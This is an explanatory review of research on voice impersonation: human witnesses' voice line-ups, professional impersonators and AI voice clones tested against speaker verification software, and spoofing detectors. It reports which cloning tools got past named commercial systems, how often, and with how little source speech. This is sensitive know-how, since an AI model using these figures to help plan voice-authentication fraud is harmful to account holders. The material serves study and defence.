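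Adding the suspected impersonator to the line-up may not help. In the Bildt experiments, the impersonator's natural voice received at most 10% of any group's "yes" answers, although he was the speaker they had heard. A change of dialect alone can make a speaker this hard to recognize. Sjostrom and colleagues recorded a Swede who used both the Stockholm and Scanian dialects every day, and tested 80 listeners with line-ups of five voices. The average d-prime was 1.90 when he used the dialect they had first heard him speak, but fell to 0.18, which was not reliably different from guessing, when he switched.

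Sullivan adds that listeners could not disregard dialect when told to, and that speaking the dialect themselves did not help. Since accent is one of the things professional impersonators copy best, a witness may have little chance of recognising an impersonator who is speaking normally. Schlichting and Sullivan's results suggest that a line-up would work better if it included the imitation, but the police would need a recording of it or a suspect willing to perform it.

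The choice of foils also matters. The fourth foil in the Bildt line-ups received up to a third of one group's "yes" answers, for reasons nobody had anticipated. In England and Wales, the voice parade procedure is modelled on the one for eyewitnesses, and according to McDougall, researchers still need to work out how best to select the foils. Zetterholm and colleagues warn against relying only on a witness's positive answers. Among listeners who didn't know Bildt, his share of the "yes" answers was 45% after the speech and 37% after the recipe, but the d-primes did not differ significantly.

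Real witnesses also have to remember the voice for longer than the Swedish listeners, who heard the line-up in the same session as the imitation. In a classic experiment that Sjostrom and colleagues cite, recognition of an unfamiliar voice had dropped to 68.5% after two weeks. A delay may do less to protect a well-known person who has been imitated, because a witness who has already named the voice only has to remember the name.

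Sullivan argues that courts should not dismiss witnesses for wearing a hearing aid if it restores near-normal hearing. Sweden's National Police Board issued rules in 2005 on when the police may use voice line-ups, and suggested that the police consult phoneticians.

These experiments do not show how often impersonation misleads real witnesses. They mostly involve professionals imitating public figures, whose voices are easy to study and whose usual topics are well known. Someone trying to incriminate a neighbour would more likely be an amateur, and the untrained speakers in the French experiment were much better at hiding their own voices than at copying another person's. According to Sjostrom and colleagues, criminals who imitate tend to put on a regional or social dialect rather than copy an individual. A witness who hears a false accent may describe the wrong kind of person, so the police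 may never put the speaker in a line-up.

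## Can professional impersonators get past speaker verification?

Speaker verification software compares only sound, so an impersonator can't rely on a familiar topic, a catchphrase or the listener's willingness to believe, as they could when deceiving a person. Between 2004 and 2015, researchers in Sweden, Switzerland, Finland and India tested imitations, mostly by professionals, on the systems of the time. Some systems made no more errors than usual, while one made about twice as many. Today's neural systems work differently, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

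### An imitator who fooled people but not software

Mariéthoz and Bengio (2005), in *Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?*, tested a system against one professional who already knew how to imitate the customers he was impersonating. The system accepted any spoken words and used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which describes a voice as a collection of typical sounds, each with an average and a spread. It withstood his attempts, even though people could not tell his imitations from the customers' real voices.

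The imitator did significantly better when he knew what words the customer had used, but still not well enough to get in. Some of that gain may have come from the words rather than his voice, because two recordings of the same words share vowels and consonants, which makes them more alike to software that compares sounds. A test of one imitator can't show that such systems were safe from everybody, but it does show that an imitation good enough for listeners can fail against a machine.

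### Why prosody counted for so little

Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013) suggest a likely reason in *I-vectors meet imitators*. Professionals tend to exaggerate prosody, word choice and personal quirks, whereas verification systems of that period mostly used the short-term spectrum, which is how sound energy is spread across frequencies within a few hundredths of a second.

The system that Zetterholm and colleagues used for the four spoken digits is a typical example. It took a 25.6 ms slice of the recording every 10 ms. In each slice it measured the energy in 24 frequency bands between 300 and 3,400 Hz, roughly the range of a telephone line. It then reduced the shape of this spectrum to 12 numbers, called cepstral coefficients. The first few coefficients describe the broad shape, which mostly reflects the resonances of the vocal tract. The speaker's F0 produces a peak much further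 along the series, so keeping only the first 12 coefficients removes most of the information about pitch. The system also recorded the loudness of each slice and how fast the loudness and the coefficients were changing, but it had no explicit measure of a phrase's melody.

A GMM that accepts any text also discards the order of the slices, so shuffling them would not change its score.

The other part of the explanation is that the short-term spectrum depends on anatomy, which practice cannot change. If both parts were right, matching pitch would help impersonators little, and they would struggle to improve their scores in any other way.

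### The formant that raised the score

The digit experiment supports the first part. Zetterholm and colleagues found no clear relation between the professional's average pitch and his score, and some low-scoring imitations were closer to the target's pitch than higher-scoring ones. Both targets spoke the digits in a fairly flat melody with a slight rise at the end, which the professional copied in all his imitations, whatever their scores. His pronunciation of the last vowel, which every listener mentioned, also had little effect on the system's scores.

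Blomberg, Elenius and Zetterholm (2004), in *Speaker verification scores and acoustic analysis of a professional impersonator*, compared the impersonator's verification scores with the formants of the vowels. For both targets, the score rose strongly as the second formant approached the target's. The relationship was less clear for the first and third formants. Speakers can change the second formant by moving the tongue, so skill can make some difference despite the limits of anatomy.

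These correlations don't prove that the second formant caused the increase, because he changed several things at once and the analysis included his natural voice. A preliminary analysis suggested that scores rose as his fourth formant moved away from the target, but the telephone recordings stopped at 4,000 Hz, too low to measure that formant reliably.

It is also uncertain whether the system would have accepted him, because neither paper sets a threshold for acceptance. The score was a log-likelihood ratio, so his best average of 0.18 means that his digits fitted the model of the closest target slightly better than the model of speakers in general. All his other averages were negative. One paper prints one of these as 0.82, but a minus sign must be missing, since Zetterholm and colleagues later give −0.82. Elenius's thesis remains the better evidence that people could get into this kind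 of system with practice, though it does not show that professionals in particular could.

### Finnish impersonators against three systems

In Finland, Hautamäki and colleagues had one professional impersonator imitate five well-known public figures, and tested the imitations on a GMM-UBM system and an i-vector system. Imitation slightly raised the i-vector system's false acceptance rate, but the researchers considered the increase small compared with the effect of replayed recordings or machine voice conversion.

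The group compared software with listeners in *Comparison of human listeners and speaker verification systems using voice mimicry data* (2014) and again in *Automatic versus human speaker verification* (2015). The later paper added a third system, which scored i-vectors with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). PLDA learns which differences usually separate speakers and which occur between recordings of the same person. The table lists the EERs.

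| System | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GMM-UBM | 10.83% | 10.31% |
| i-vectors, cosine similarity | 6.80% | 13.76% |
| i-vectors, PLDA | 4.36% | 7.38% |

These numbers understate the risk to a system that keeps its threshold. When impostors get better, researchers calculate the new EER at a stricter threshold, where the system also rejects more genuine customers. A bank that did not know about the imitators would keep the old threshold. If the genuine recordings stayed the same, the second system would still reject 6.80% of customers at that threshold, but it would accept at least 13.76% of imitations, because a more lenient threshold can only let more of them in. That is about one in seven or more, compared with one in 15 before.

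The spectral explanation doesn't account for the differences between the systems. I-vectors come from the same kind of mixture model that GMM-UBM uses, so the systems start from similar information. Yet imitation doubled the error rate of one and slightly reduced that of another. Perhaps the GMM-UBM system already mistook so many ordinary speakers for one another that imitation caused few additional errors. The PLDA system lost some of its advantage under imitation but still had the lowest error rate of the three.

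### Listeners made about as many mistakes

If software ignores the features that impersonators imitate best, listeners should make more mistakes than software does. The Swiss experiment fits this prediction, but the Finnish one, *Automatic versus human speaker verification*, doesn't. With impersonator A, the average listener made 8 errors in 34 trials and the automatic systems made 6. With impersonator B, the average listener made 7 errors in 28 trials and the systems made 7 to 9.

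Listeners were wrong in about a quarter of the trials, and the systems were wrong in 18 to 32%. With so few trials, a difference of one or two errors means little. The totals also don't show how many of the errors were accepted imitations. Listeners found it even harder to recognise people who were deliberately hiding their identity.

Participants' self-descriptions predicted their accuracy only when the test included voices they knew. In those tests, the self-descriptions explained 59% of the variation in accuracy. Familiarity also mattered in the Swedish results on Carl Bildt, though there it made listeners more likely to accept the imitation.

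### Some pairs succeeded and others failed

Success also varied by impersonator and target, which the averages don't show. *Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems* (2017), a news release on the Finnish research, describes two professionals who imitated eight public figures and fooled both systems and listeners with some of the imitations. The researchers also tested disguise, rather than impersonation, by asking 60 ordinary Finnish speakers to disguise their age. Trying to sound like a child worked well against both software and people.

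Nuance, which sells voice verification, responded to the headline with *Can cyber criminals “compromise speech recognition systems with ease”?*, arguing that impostors did no better by imitating than by speaking normally. It acknowledges that the EER rose in four cases, but dismisses them as statistically irrelevant because the sample was small. A small sample is a good reason for caution, but it cannot show that imitation has no effect. Nuance's stronger point is that the systems tested had high error rates even without imitation and did not use deep neural networks, as its own products do.

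If natural resemblance gives an impersonator a head start, as it seemed to in the digit experiment, success should depend on the pairing of impersonator and target. A professional's large repertoire may include a few people who already sound like the professional and many who don't. Testing only the most famous targets would then be a poor measure of the professional's best chance of getting past verification.

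### Larger effects in India and Italy

Imitation was more effective in some other experiments. George, Kumar and colleagues (2015) report in *Minimizing the false alarm probability of speaker verification systems for mimicked speech* that it "drastically" increased false acceptances on several i-vector systems. They reduced the problem by measuring the spectrum differently.

The group then changed how the system made its decision in *Improving Robustness of Speaker Verification Against Mimicked Speech* (George, Kumar and colleagues, 2016). The best earlier version drew a boundary between the target and other speakers and measured how far a recording lay from it. The new version measured how close the recording was to the target and to the other speakers. It also gave extra weight to the most informative training examples, and together these changes lowered the EER by 3.39 percentage points.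 Both versions used i-vectors, so vulnerability to imitation depended on the decision method as well as on the features.

Impedovo, Longo and colleagues, in *An investigation on voice mimicry attacks to a speaker recognition system* (2022), used more impersonators than the earlier experiments. They had 24 recordings of 17 impersonators imitating 22 Italian politicians and entertainers. They tested GMM-UBM and i-vectors, which were older methods by then. The software had to identify the speaker by picking the best match from a list, rather than verify one claimed identity.

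The next table gives their results for five-second clips. Precision is the share of clips the software assigns to a person that really belong to that person. Recall is the share of a person's clips that the software assigns correctly.

| Test | GMM-UBM precision | GMM-UBM recall | i-vector precision | i-vector recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities only | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Imitations added | 80.5% | 96.2% | 73.7% | 95.6% |
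| Imitations added, imitators' own voices on the list | 86.5% | 95.9% | 84.6% | 95.8% |

The software continued to recognise the celebrities but also attributed many imitations to people on its list. The experiment lacks an important control, because Impedovo and colleagues never tested the imitators' normal voices while the imitators were missing from the list. Software that has to choose somebody will assign any stranger to a celebrity, even one who isn't imitating anyone. The GMM-UBM system could classify a voice as belonging to nobody on the list, but the description of the i-vector system mentions no such option. Precision also depends on how many imitations the researchers add, so it can't serve as a false acceptance rate.

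The last row is better evidence because the software could have chosen the imitator. When the imitators were on the list and spoke normally, precision was at least 99.7% on both systems, so imitation made them harder to recognise. The results don't show how often the software mistook an imitator for the intended celebrity rather than for somebody else.

Precision under attack was higher with longer clips. With one second of speech, it fell to 70.9% for GMM-UBM and 64.2% for i-vectors. Adding models of the imitations to the list also helped the i-vector system, bringing its precision on five-second clips back up to 98.2%. This defence requires recordings of the impersonator, so a bank could hardly use it against one it had never heard.

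### A forensic method that missed the real politician

Forensic examiners can spend days on a recording and choose which sounds to compare, so their methods might resist imitation better. In *Robustness of Spectral Moments* (2004), Eriksson, Cepeda and colleagues tested one such method on recordings from the Bildt experiments. The recordings included two professional and three amateur imitations of Bildt, Bildt's own voice, and the natural voices of the three amateurs and one of the professionals.

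An examiner picks a sound that every speaker produces several times. Here it was the *ljö* in *miljöpartiet*, the Swedish Green Party, with five examples of each of the ten voices. Software treats the spectrum at each moment as a distribution over frequency and calculates its mean and variance. As the sound continues, these two values trace a path on a chart. The software encloses the path in the smallest rectangle that fits and uses the rectangle's position, size and tilt to identify the voice.

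The method assigned only two of the 25 imitated examples to Bildt, one from each professional. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that it was not overly sensitive to imitation. But it also failed to assign him any of his five genuine examples, and a method that can't recognise Bildt offers little protection against people who imitate him. Random guessing among ten voices would have assigned him two or three of the 25 imitations, so two is no better than chance.

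The test was also easier than a real case, because the researchers used the same examples to build the method and to test it. Even so, the method picked the right person for only 30 of the 50 examples, counting someone's natural and imitated voices as one person. Eriksson and colleagues call the work a pilot study and attribute the result to the small amount of data.

The method misattributed three of five examples of a professional's natural voice to Bildt, but attributed only one of five examples from his imitation to Bildt. The researchers suggest that natural resemblance may have contributed to the professional's success with listeners. If so, some of what audiences admire as skill may come from choosing a target he already sounds like, although five examples of one syllable are very weak evidence.

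### No test on current systems

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of professional impersonators against a speaker verification system from 2023 or later. The closest result is from 2018, when Kinnunen and colleagues found that amateurs failed to get past an early neural system. Researchers now use newer neural systems mostly to study synthetic speech. For example, *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tests voice clones on the neural network ECAPA-TDNN.

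A lack of recordings used to make this question hard to test. Gu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Speaker Profiles for Impersonation Audio Detection*, list three earlier collections, none with more than two imitators or six targets. Their own collection, taken from entertainment programmes, has 408 professional imitators and 799 targets, but they used it to test spoofing detectors, not speaker verification.

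Their collection would also need recordings of the targets, because its genuine speech comes from the impersonators speaking as themselves. That speech would provide the zero-effort attempts. About half of the roughly 18,900 imitated clips are singing, and most of the others are dubbing. Fewer than 900 contain conversation, the kind of speech a caller to a bank would use.

It is hard to predict how well professionals would do against current systems. These systems make far fewer errors with ordinary speakers than older ones did, so they should be harder for an impersonator to fool. But the embeddings that Carbonneau and colleagues studied capture pitch range, which the professional in the digit experiment copied very well. The old explanation for why impersonators fail may therefore no longer fully apply.

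An impersonator's chance of success also depends on the system's threshold. The 2026 test of voice clones used one that accepts only 0.01% of ordinary wrong speakers, far stricter than the thresholds behind the Finnish results. If impostors' scores follow a normal curve, an increase in false acceptances from 6.80% to 13.76% corresponds to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift would raise a rate of 0.01% to roughly 0.045%, or one attempt in 2,200. This estimate assumes that imitation helps everybody equally, but the Finnish results suggest that it doesn't. A professional whose voice is naturally similar to the target's could do much better than one in 2,200, while most others might never be accepted.

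## How well do current AI voice clones do on the same tests?

Human impersonators are limited by their anatomy, but cloning software calculates the sound directly, so no physical limit keeps it from matching even the target's highest formants. Clones also have weaknesses, though these are mostly different from those of human impersonators.

### From a short recording to new speech

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe how software typically makes a clone:

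1. A speaker encoder summarises a recording of the target as an embedding.
2. An acoustic model, which has already learned from other people's speech, combines the embedding with a text and predicts how the energy of the target's speech would spread across frequencies from moment to moment.
3. A vocoder, a program that generates audio, turns this prediction into sound.

Verification software also compares embeddings, so a clone is built from the same kind of summary that the software checks. This should help clones more in fooling software than in fooling people.

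Another method, voice conversion, starts with a recording of somebody else saying the words. The software keeps the words and pitch movements but replaces the speaker's timbre with the target's, so the result is partly a human performance.

Cloning used to require much more speech from the target. In *The Crux of Voice (In)Security* (2019), Neupane, Saxena and colleagues used Festvox, an academic voice conversion tool that researchers had also used in a 2015 experiment. They warned that newer software might be harder to detect. Wang, Chen and colleagues write in *From One Stolen Utterance* (2025) that earlier tests of cloning attacks either needed five minutes to an hour of the target's speech or used targets whose voices were in the software's training data. Their own tests used one recording of less than 15 seconds.

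### Does a clone sound like its target?

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid recorded 220 speakers in the United States and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs software, using the speaker's responses to just two prompts. The 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The clips averaged about 5 seconds, and the instructions didn't mention that some voices might be artificial. For the pairs with two different people, the researchers used software to find voices that sounded alike.

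In *VIPBench* (November 2026), Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners a similar question about 100 American public figures. The real clips came from interviews and podcasts, and Cartesia's Sonic 3 program made each clone from one such clip. Clips averaged 11.6 seconds. When a pair had two different people, they shared a gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

The table shows how often listeners said they had heard one person. The first column of figures gives the median listener's rate, and the second gives the average for all pairs of that kind.

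| Pair | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11% | 26% |

The clones seem to have done much worse in the second experiment, but so did the real recordings. People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners judged 31% of the genuine pairs to be two different people. On a scale where 0 is a similar-sounding stranger and 100 is a second real recording of the same person, the clones would score about 81 in the first experiment and 77 in the second. This comparison is rough, since one column contains medians and the other averages, but it suggests that both programs came similarly close to the real voice.

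Tang and Groh's clones were also at a disadvantage. The software made each clone from one interview, and listeners compared it with a recording from another, so differences between the two interviews added to those introduced by cloning.

Some clones were much more convincing than others. In 58% of Tang and Groh's 400 clone pairs, most listeners thought the clone was the target speaker. In 26%, most thought it was someone else, and the vote was tied in the rest. Each pair got only about ten answers, so some of this variation is chance.

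### Does it sound like a real person?

A separate group of 300 listeners heard Barrington and colleagues' clips one at a time and judged whether each voice was real or artificial. In three other experiments, listeners made much the same judgment about clones from ElevenLabs.

*Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners on 80 clips in both languages, half real and half cloned, from audiobooks and celebrity interviews. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of people with clones of the same voices. The figure of 40 clones and the percentages below come from Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones Study Finds*. Wang and colleagues had 30 listeners aged 18 to 30 judge 100 pairs, each with one genuine and one cloned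 voice.

| Experiment | Speech used for each clone | Real voices judged real | Clones judged real | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Responses to two prompts | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| San Segundo and colleagues | 1 to 2 minutes | 66% | 48% | 0.5 |
| Lavan and colleagues | A few minutes | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Under 15 seconds | 69% | 68% | 0.0 |

The d-primes are rough calculations from the average rates, and the percentages for San Segundo and colleagues average over both groups of listeners and all types of clip. In all four experiments, listeners mistook about a third of the real voices for machines. An overall accuracy of around 60%, the kind of figure usually quoted in headlines, therefore reflects listeners' distrust of real voices as well as the quality of the clones.

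The clones' results vary much more. The amount of speech used to make each clone doesn't explain the variation, since the most successful clones were made from less than 15 seconds of speech. Language may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues recruited their listeners on a Chinese university campus, but most of the recordings in their study were in English. San Segundo and colleagues found that listeners were sometimes much worse at detecting clones in a foreign language. Spanish listeners caught 71% of the clones in Spanish interviews and 49% in Japanese ones, while Japanese listeners caught 49% in Japanese interviews and 39% in Spanish ones.

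San Segundo and colleagues generated at least three versions of each cloned clip and picked the best, as a careful forger might, while Barrington and colleagues generated theirs automatically.

The headline of Queen Mary University of London's news release on the work by Lavan and colleagues, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, fits the averages better than the individual voices. Some clones sounded much less real than the person they copied, and others sounded more real. The study used one short clip of each voice, so these differences might come from the clips rather than the voices. On average, the clones did not sound more real than people, although psychologists have found that artificial faces can look more real than real ones, an effect they call hyperrealism.

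Barrington and colleagues found that listeners told real voices from AI ones more accurately when clips were longer or the speech was spontaneous. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 new clips, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for spontaneous speech, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. That may help people notice an AI voice, but it is less clear that it would help them notice that the caller is the wrong person. In the identity test, listeners who heard longer clips were more likely to say that both voices were the same person. The analysis combined real pairs with clone pairs, so it doesn't show whether longer clips made the clones more convincing.

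### Does a machine accept it?

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on verification software, with five cloning programs, eight voice authentication systems and 7,200 speakers. XTTS, ElevenLabs and VALL-E X generate speech from text, while FreeVC and DDDM-VC convert another person's speech into the cloned voice. The table shows the share of cloned clips that four of the authentication systems accepted. The first three are open source, and the fourth is from iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that sells voice authentication.

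| System | XTTS | ElevenLabs | VALL-E X | FreeVC | DDDM-VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 91% | 86% | 81% | 11% | 33% |
| ResNet | 97% | 87% | 80% | 12% | 39% |
| Resemblyzer | 77% | 74% | 86% | 4% | 50% |
| iFLYTEK | 77% | 81% | 68% | 27% | 42% |

The tests of ElevenLabs and iFLYTEK each used fewer than 500 speakers because of the cost of commercial services, but most of the other figures come from tests on 7,182 speakers.

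Voice conversion did much worse than text-to-speech, possibly because some of the original speaker's voice remains after conversion. Sun and colleagues describe this problem in one family of voice conversion programs. If that is the reason, a converted voice is like a human impersonation, which also keeps some of the impersonator's own voice.

Repeated attempts reveal how much success depended on the target. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 11% of FreeVC's clips. If every target were equally easy to clone, ten attempts would get past the system for about 70% of them:

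$$1-(1-0.1123)^{10} \approx 0.70$$

The actual figure was 36%, so the successes must have clustered on certain people. With XTTS, ten attempts were enough for 99% of the targets, so almost nobody's voice can have been difficult to clone. The target's gender made no significant difference across the five programs, and age groups differed by less than 6 percentage points. Human impersonators did far better with targets who already sounded like them, but that advantage doesn't apply to text-to-speech, which doesn't use the impersonator's own voice.

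For the open-source systems, the acceptance rate depends on where the tester sets the threshold. Commercial products come with their own, so they are better evidence of what a clone could do in practice. Wang and colleagues tested four of them with 18 volunteers in their twenties and thirties:

- **WeChat.** The Chinese messaging app lets users log in by reading out digits. It accepted 30% of the clips from XTTS and 24% from VALL-E X.
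- **A national bank's app.** It accepted 45% of the clips from XTTS and 31% from VALL-E X. Within three attempts, a clone passed for about two-thirds of the volunteers with either program.
- **Amazon Echo.** This smart speaker always took XTTS's clones for the enrolled user when asked who was speaking, and let them make purchases in 83% of attempts. VALL-E X managed 78% and 39%.
- **Alibaba's TmallGenie.** This smart speaker accepted every clip from XTTS and at least 94% from VALL-E X in each task.

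The volunteers made their recordings in controlled conditions, so a clone from a noisy video might do worse. The bank uses other security checks, which the researchers did not try to get past. The bank, Amazon and Alibaba acknowledged the vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues also varied the length and quality of the recordings used to clone the voices of 2,418 audiobook readers. The success rate was 65% with 5 seconds of speech, 80% with 15 seconds and 85% with 30 seconds, so extra speech helped less after the first 15 seconds. Noise had a much larger effect, and only 4% of the clones succeeded when it was as strong as the speech.

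Listeners found clones from FreeVC and VALL-E X about equally convincing, but speaker-verification software accepted far more of VALL-E X's. In the listening test, people thought the clone and the genuine recording came from the same speaker 57% of the time for FreeVC and 56% for VALL-E X. The software, ECAPA-TDNN, accepted 11% of FreeVC's clips and 81% of VALL-E X's. The listeners heard no pairs of real recordings, so their scores have no baseline, but the comparison between the two programs still holds.

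Tang and Groh found a related mismatch between their listeners' answers and the similarity scores from 11 speech models. With every model, listeners said "same person" less often for high-scoring clones and blends of two cloned voices than for real recordings with similar scores. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that listeners will hear the same person when the voice is cloned than when it is real.

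### Where clones still fall short

Sun and colleagues explain that software trained to minimise its average error tends to make a voice sound more like the average speaker's. The clone sounds human but loses some of what makes the individual distinctive. Professional impersonators often make the opposite mistake and exaggerate the target's peculiarities.

The loss is easiest to hear in prosody. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) cloned three speakers from 15-second samples with ElevenLabs and two open-source programs, StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2. They also reduced the pitch variation in real recordings of the speakers to 30% of the original. Twenty-eight British listeners rated how natural short clips sounded, and another 27 rated how similar each clip was to the speaker.

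ElevenLabs did not differ significantly from real speech on either scale, though such a small experiment could have missed a modest difference. The other two programs scored lower. The flattened human speech scored about as low as XTTS-v2 on both scales, so flat intonation alone can make a real person sound less natural and less like themselves. Bakkouche and colleagues didn't measure the clones' pitch, so they could not confirm that flat intonation caused the clones' low ratings.

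XTTS did very well against verification software in tests by Wang and colleagues. This software seems to give little weight to rhythm, so some faults that bother listeners may hardly affect the score.

Questions may be particularly hard to clone in Mandarin, where intonation alone can turn a statement into a question. In an October 2026 pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used singing-voice conversion software to clone four women's voices. Seventeen listeners heard pairs of very short sentences and judged whether the same woman had spoken both. With statements, they were right about 87% of the time whether or not the pair included a clone. With questions, they were right 95% of the time for two real recordings but only 83% when one was a clone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the real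 pairs came from two different women, while every clone was paired with the woman it copied.

Some programs' clones also sound less like the original speaker when that speaker has a heavy regional accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They gave each of three commercial programs about 20 seconds of speech per person. Then 67 listeners rated how similar each clone was to the original on a five-point scale. For two of the programs, AnyVoice and MiniMax, the odds of a higher rating were more than three times as great for speakers of standard Mandarin.

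The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially when the original had a heavy accent. The software had apparently weakened the accents, which helped strangers follow the words but removed part of the speaker's identity. According to AIP Publishing, Adank and Wang also found clones easier to understand than the originals in background noise.

Speaker embeddings did not show this problem. Once Yang and colleagues allowed for how much each person's own recordings varied, clones of accented speakers were no further from their originals than clones of standard speakers were from theirs, in all five embedding models they tried. The two groups of speakers came from different collections, so recording conditions may have contributed to the listeners' ratings. The researchers also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region, who might have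 noticed even more.

The accent made no reliable difference for ElevenLabs, but its clones received much lower ratings overall than those from the other two programs. In Bakkouche and colleagues' English test, ElevenLabs clones were the only ones to match real speech, so a program's success in one language does not reliably predict its success in another.

Listeners who know a speaker can sometimes recognise a clone by its wrong accent. One Spanish listener in the experiment by San Segundo and colleagues did so because the celebrity speaks Andalusian Spanish and the clip was in Castilian. Listeners mentioned regional accents in six of their explanations, and all six judgements were correct. Expertise may partly explain this, since 39% of the Spanish listeners had training in linguistics.

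The Acoustical Society of America's *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?* describes a test of voice-cloning software on 12 speakers, six of whom had healthy voices. The software copied healthy voices well but struggled with dysphonia, a condition that makes a voice rough, strained or breathy.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether people are better at detecting clones of voices they know. San Segundo and colleagues describe the 2015 experiment, in which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found an accuracy of about 50% whether the voice was famous, briefly familiar or unknown. When Wenger and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with a newer program, accuracy rose to about 80%, but only for famous voices. San Segundo and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity in their own study, but they relied on listeners to say whether they knew each celebrity's voice and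 did not check.

In the October pilot, the listeners personally knew two of the four women. They judged the voices in about 85% of the clone pairs to be the same person, and knowing the speaker made no significant difference to their accuracy. They gave familiar voices lower similarity ratings, averaging 3.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for strangers. But those averages include pairs of real recordings, so they suggest that people compare familiar voices more strictly in general, not that they are more suspicious of clones.

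## Do detectors built for synthetic speech catch a human impersonator?

Spoofing detectors are meant to stop the voice clones that verification software accepts. They classify a recording as live human speech or as synthetic, converted or replayed speech, usually without information about who is supposed to be speaking. They learn from thousands of labelled recordings to recognise traces such as the over-smoothed spectrum of a synthesiser or the distortion that a loudspeaker adds.

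Because a live impersonator leaves no such traces, Kinnunen and colleagues expected a defence against mimicry to be hard to devise. The mimicry studies that Sahidullah and colleagues reviewed in 2019 measured the threat but proposed no countermeasure. A bank that uses both kinds of software therefore has two chances to stop a clone but only one to stop an impersonator. However, a detector might catch impersonators by accident, and researchers can train one on imitations.

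### From synthetic speech to imitations

Zaman first tested a small neural network called LCNN, trained on ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection of genuine and machine-made speech. The test used more clips from that collection, along with clips from the collection of genuine and imitated speech used in the listening experiment. Zaman then trained detectors on the imitations. The mel-spectrogram and gammachirp features in the table both measure the energy at each frequency over time. Both are modelled on human hearing, gammachirp more closely.

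| Trained on | Tested on | Network and features | Accuracy | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | Synthetic speech | LCNN, mel-spectrogram | 95.5% | 6.1% |
| Synthetic speech | Imitations | LCNN, mel-spectrogram | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Imitations | Imitations | LCNN, mel-spectrogram | 77.0% | 23.3% |
| Imitations | Imitations | VGG16, mel-spectrogram | 79.8% | 19.5% |
| Imitations | Imitations | VGG16, gammachirp | 81.1% | 18.6% |

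The 61.3% score is even worse than it looks, because 7,117 of the 12,622 test clips were imitations, so a detector that always answered "imitated" would have scored 56%. The EER doesn't depend on that mix. The detector's EER was 35.2%, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing, which is odd if imitations contain nothing for it to find.

Differences in the recordings may explain the result. Some of the imitations came from public performances, with cheering and clapping in the background. Zaman discarded noisy clips by hand, but microphones, rooms and audio compression could still have differed between the genuine speech and the imitations. A detector could then classify some clips correctly without using any feature of the voice.

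Gu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking their genuine and imitated clips from the same kinds of programmes. They trained 28 detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on dubbing and conversation. The EERs ranged from 42% to 65%, and 20 of the 28 were above 50%. One of the detectors, AASIST, had an EER of 0.8% on synthetic speech and 47% on imitations. The languages and performers also differed from Zaman's, but these results are what one would expect if the detectors had no traces to find.

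### Training on imitations

Most of Zaman's improvement came from the training data. Training the same network on imitations instead of synthetic speech, with the same features, raised accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. The features modelled on the inner ear, which Zaman emphasises, made little difference. The best of them reached 81.1%, against 80.8% for the best standard features, and some did worse than the standard ones.

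Even the 81% may overstate the detector's accuracy on voices it has never heard. Zaman describes how the clips were divided but does not mention keeping targets, imitators or videos separate between training and testing. There were only ten targets, so the detector could have learned what those ten people, or particular videos, sound like.

Gu and colleagues trained their detectors on imitations and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The EERs were 23% to 33%. On a separate set that was mostly singing, which the training data did not include, the EERs were 27% to 37%. They then added information about speakers' ages, home provinces and jobs during training, on the theory that the traces these leave in speech are hard for an impersonator to fake. This lowered their best detector's EER from 23.3% to 22.0% on new speakers and from 27.5% to 24.0% on the singing set.

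Error rates like these are too high for a bank. If a bank received 10,000 calls from customers and ten from impersonators, Zaman's best detector, at its equal error rate of 18.6%, would catch about eight impersonators and wrongly flag 1,860 customers.

### Measuring how energy fluctuates

In April 2026, Zaman and Unoki published a different approach. They reasoned that an imitator may get the overall spectrum right but make small mistakes in how it changes over time. This is plausible, because some of the professionals in earlier studies kept their own rhythm while changing their pitch and accent.

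Their method splits a clip into 64 frequency bands between 60 and 7,600 Hz, roughly as the inner ear does, and tracks how the power in each band rises and falls. A two-dimensional Fourier transform then measures the fluctuations in both directions:

$$\text{STM} = \left|\,\text{2DFFT}\big(e_k^2[n]\big)\right|$$

Here $e_k^2[n]$ is the power in band *k* at moment *n*, and STM stands for spectro-temporal modulation. If someone speaks four syllables per second, the power in many bands rises and falls about four times per second, and the STM shows a lot of energy at 4 Hz. The STM also shows how closely the peaks and dips in power are spaced across the bands. Zaman and Unoki calculated it for whole clips and for overlapping one-second windows.

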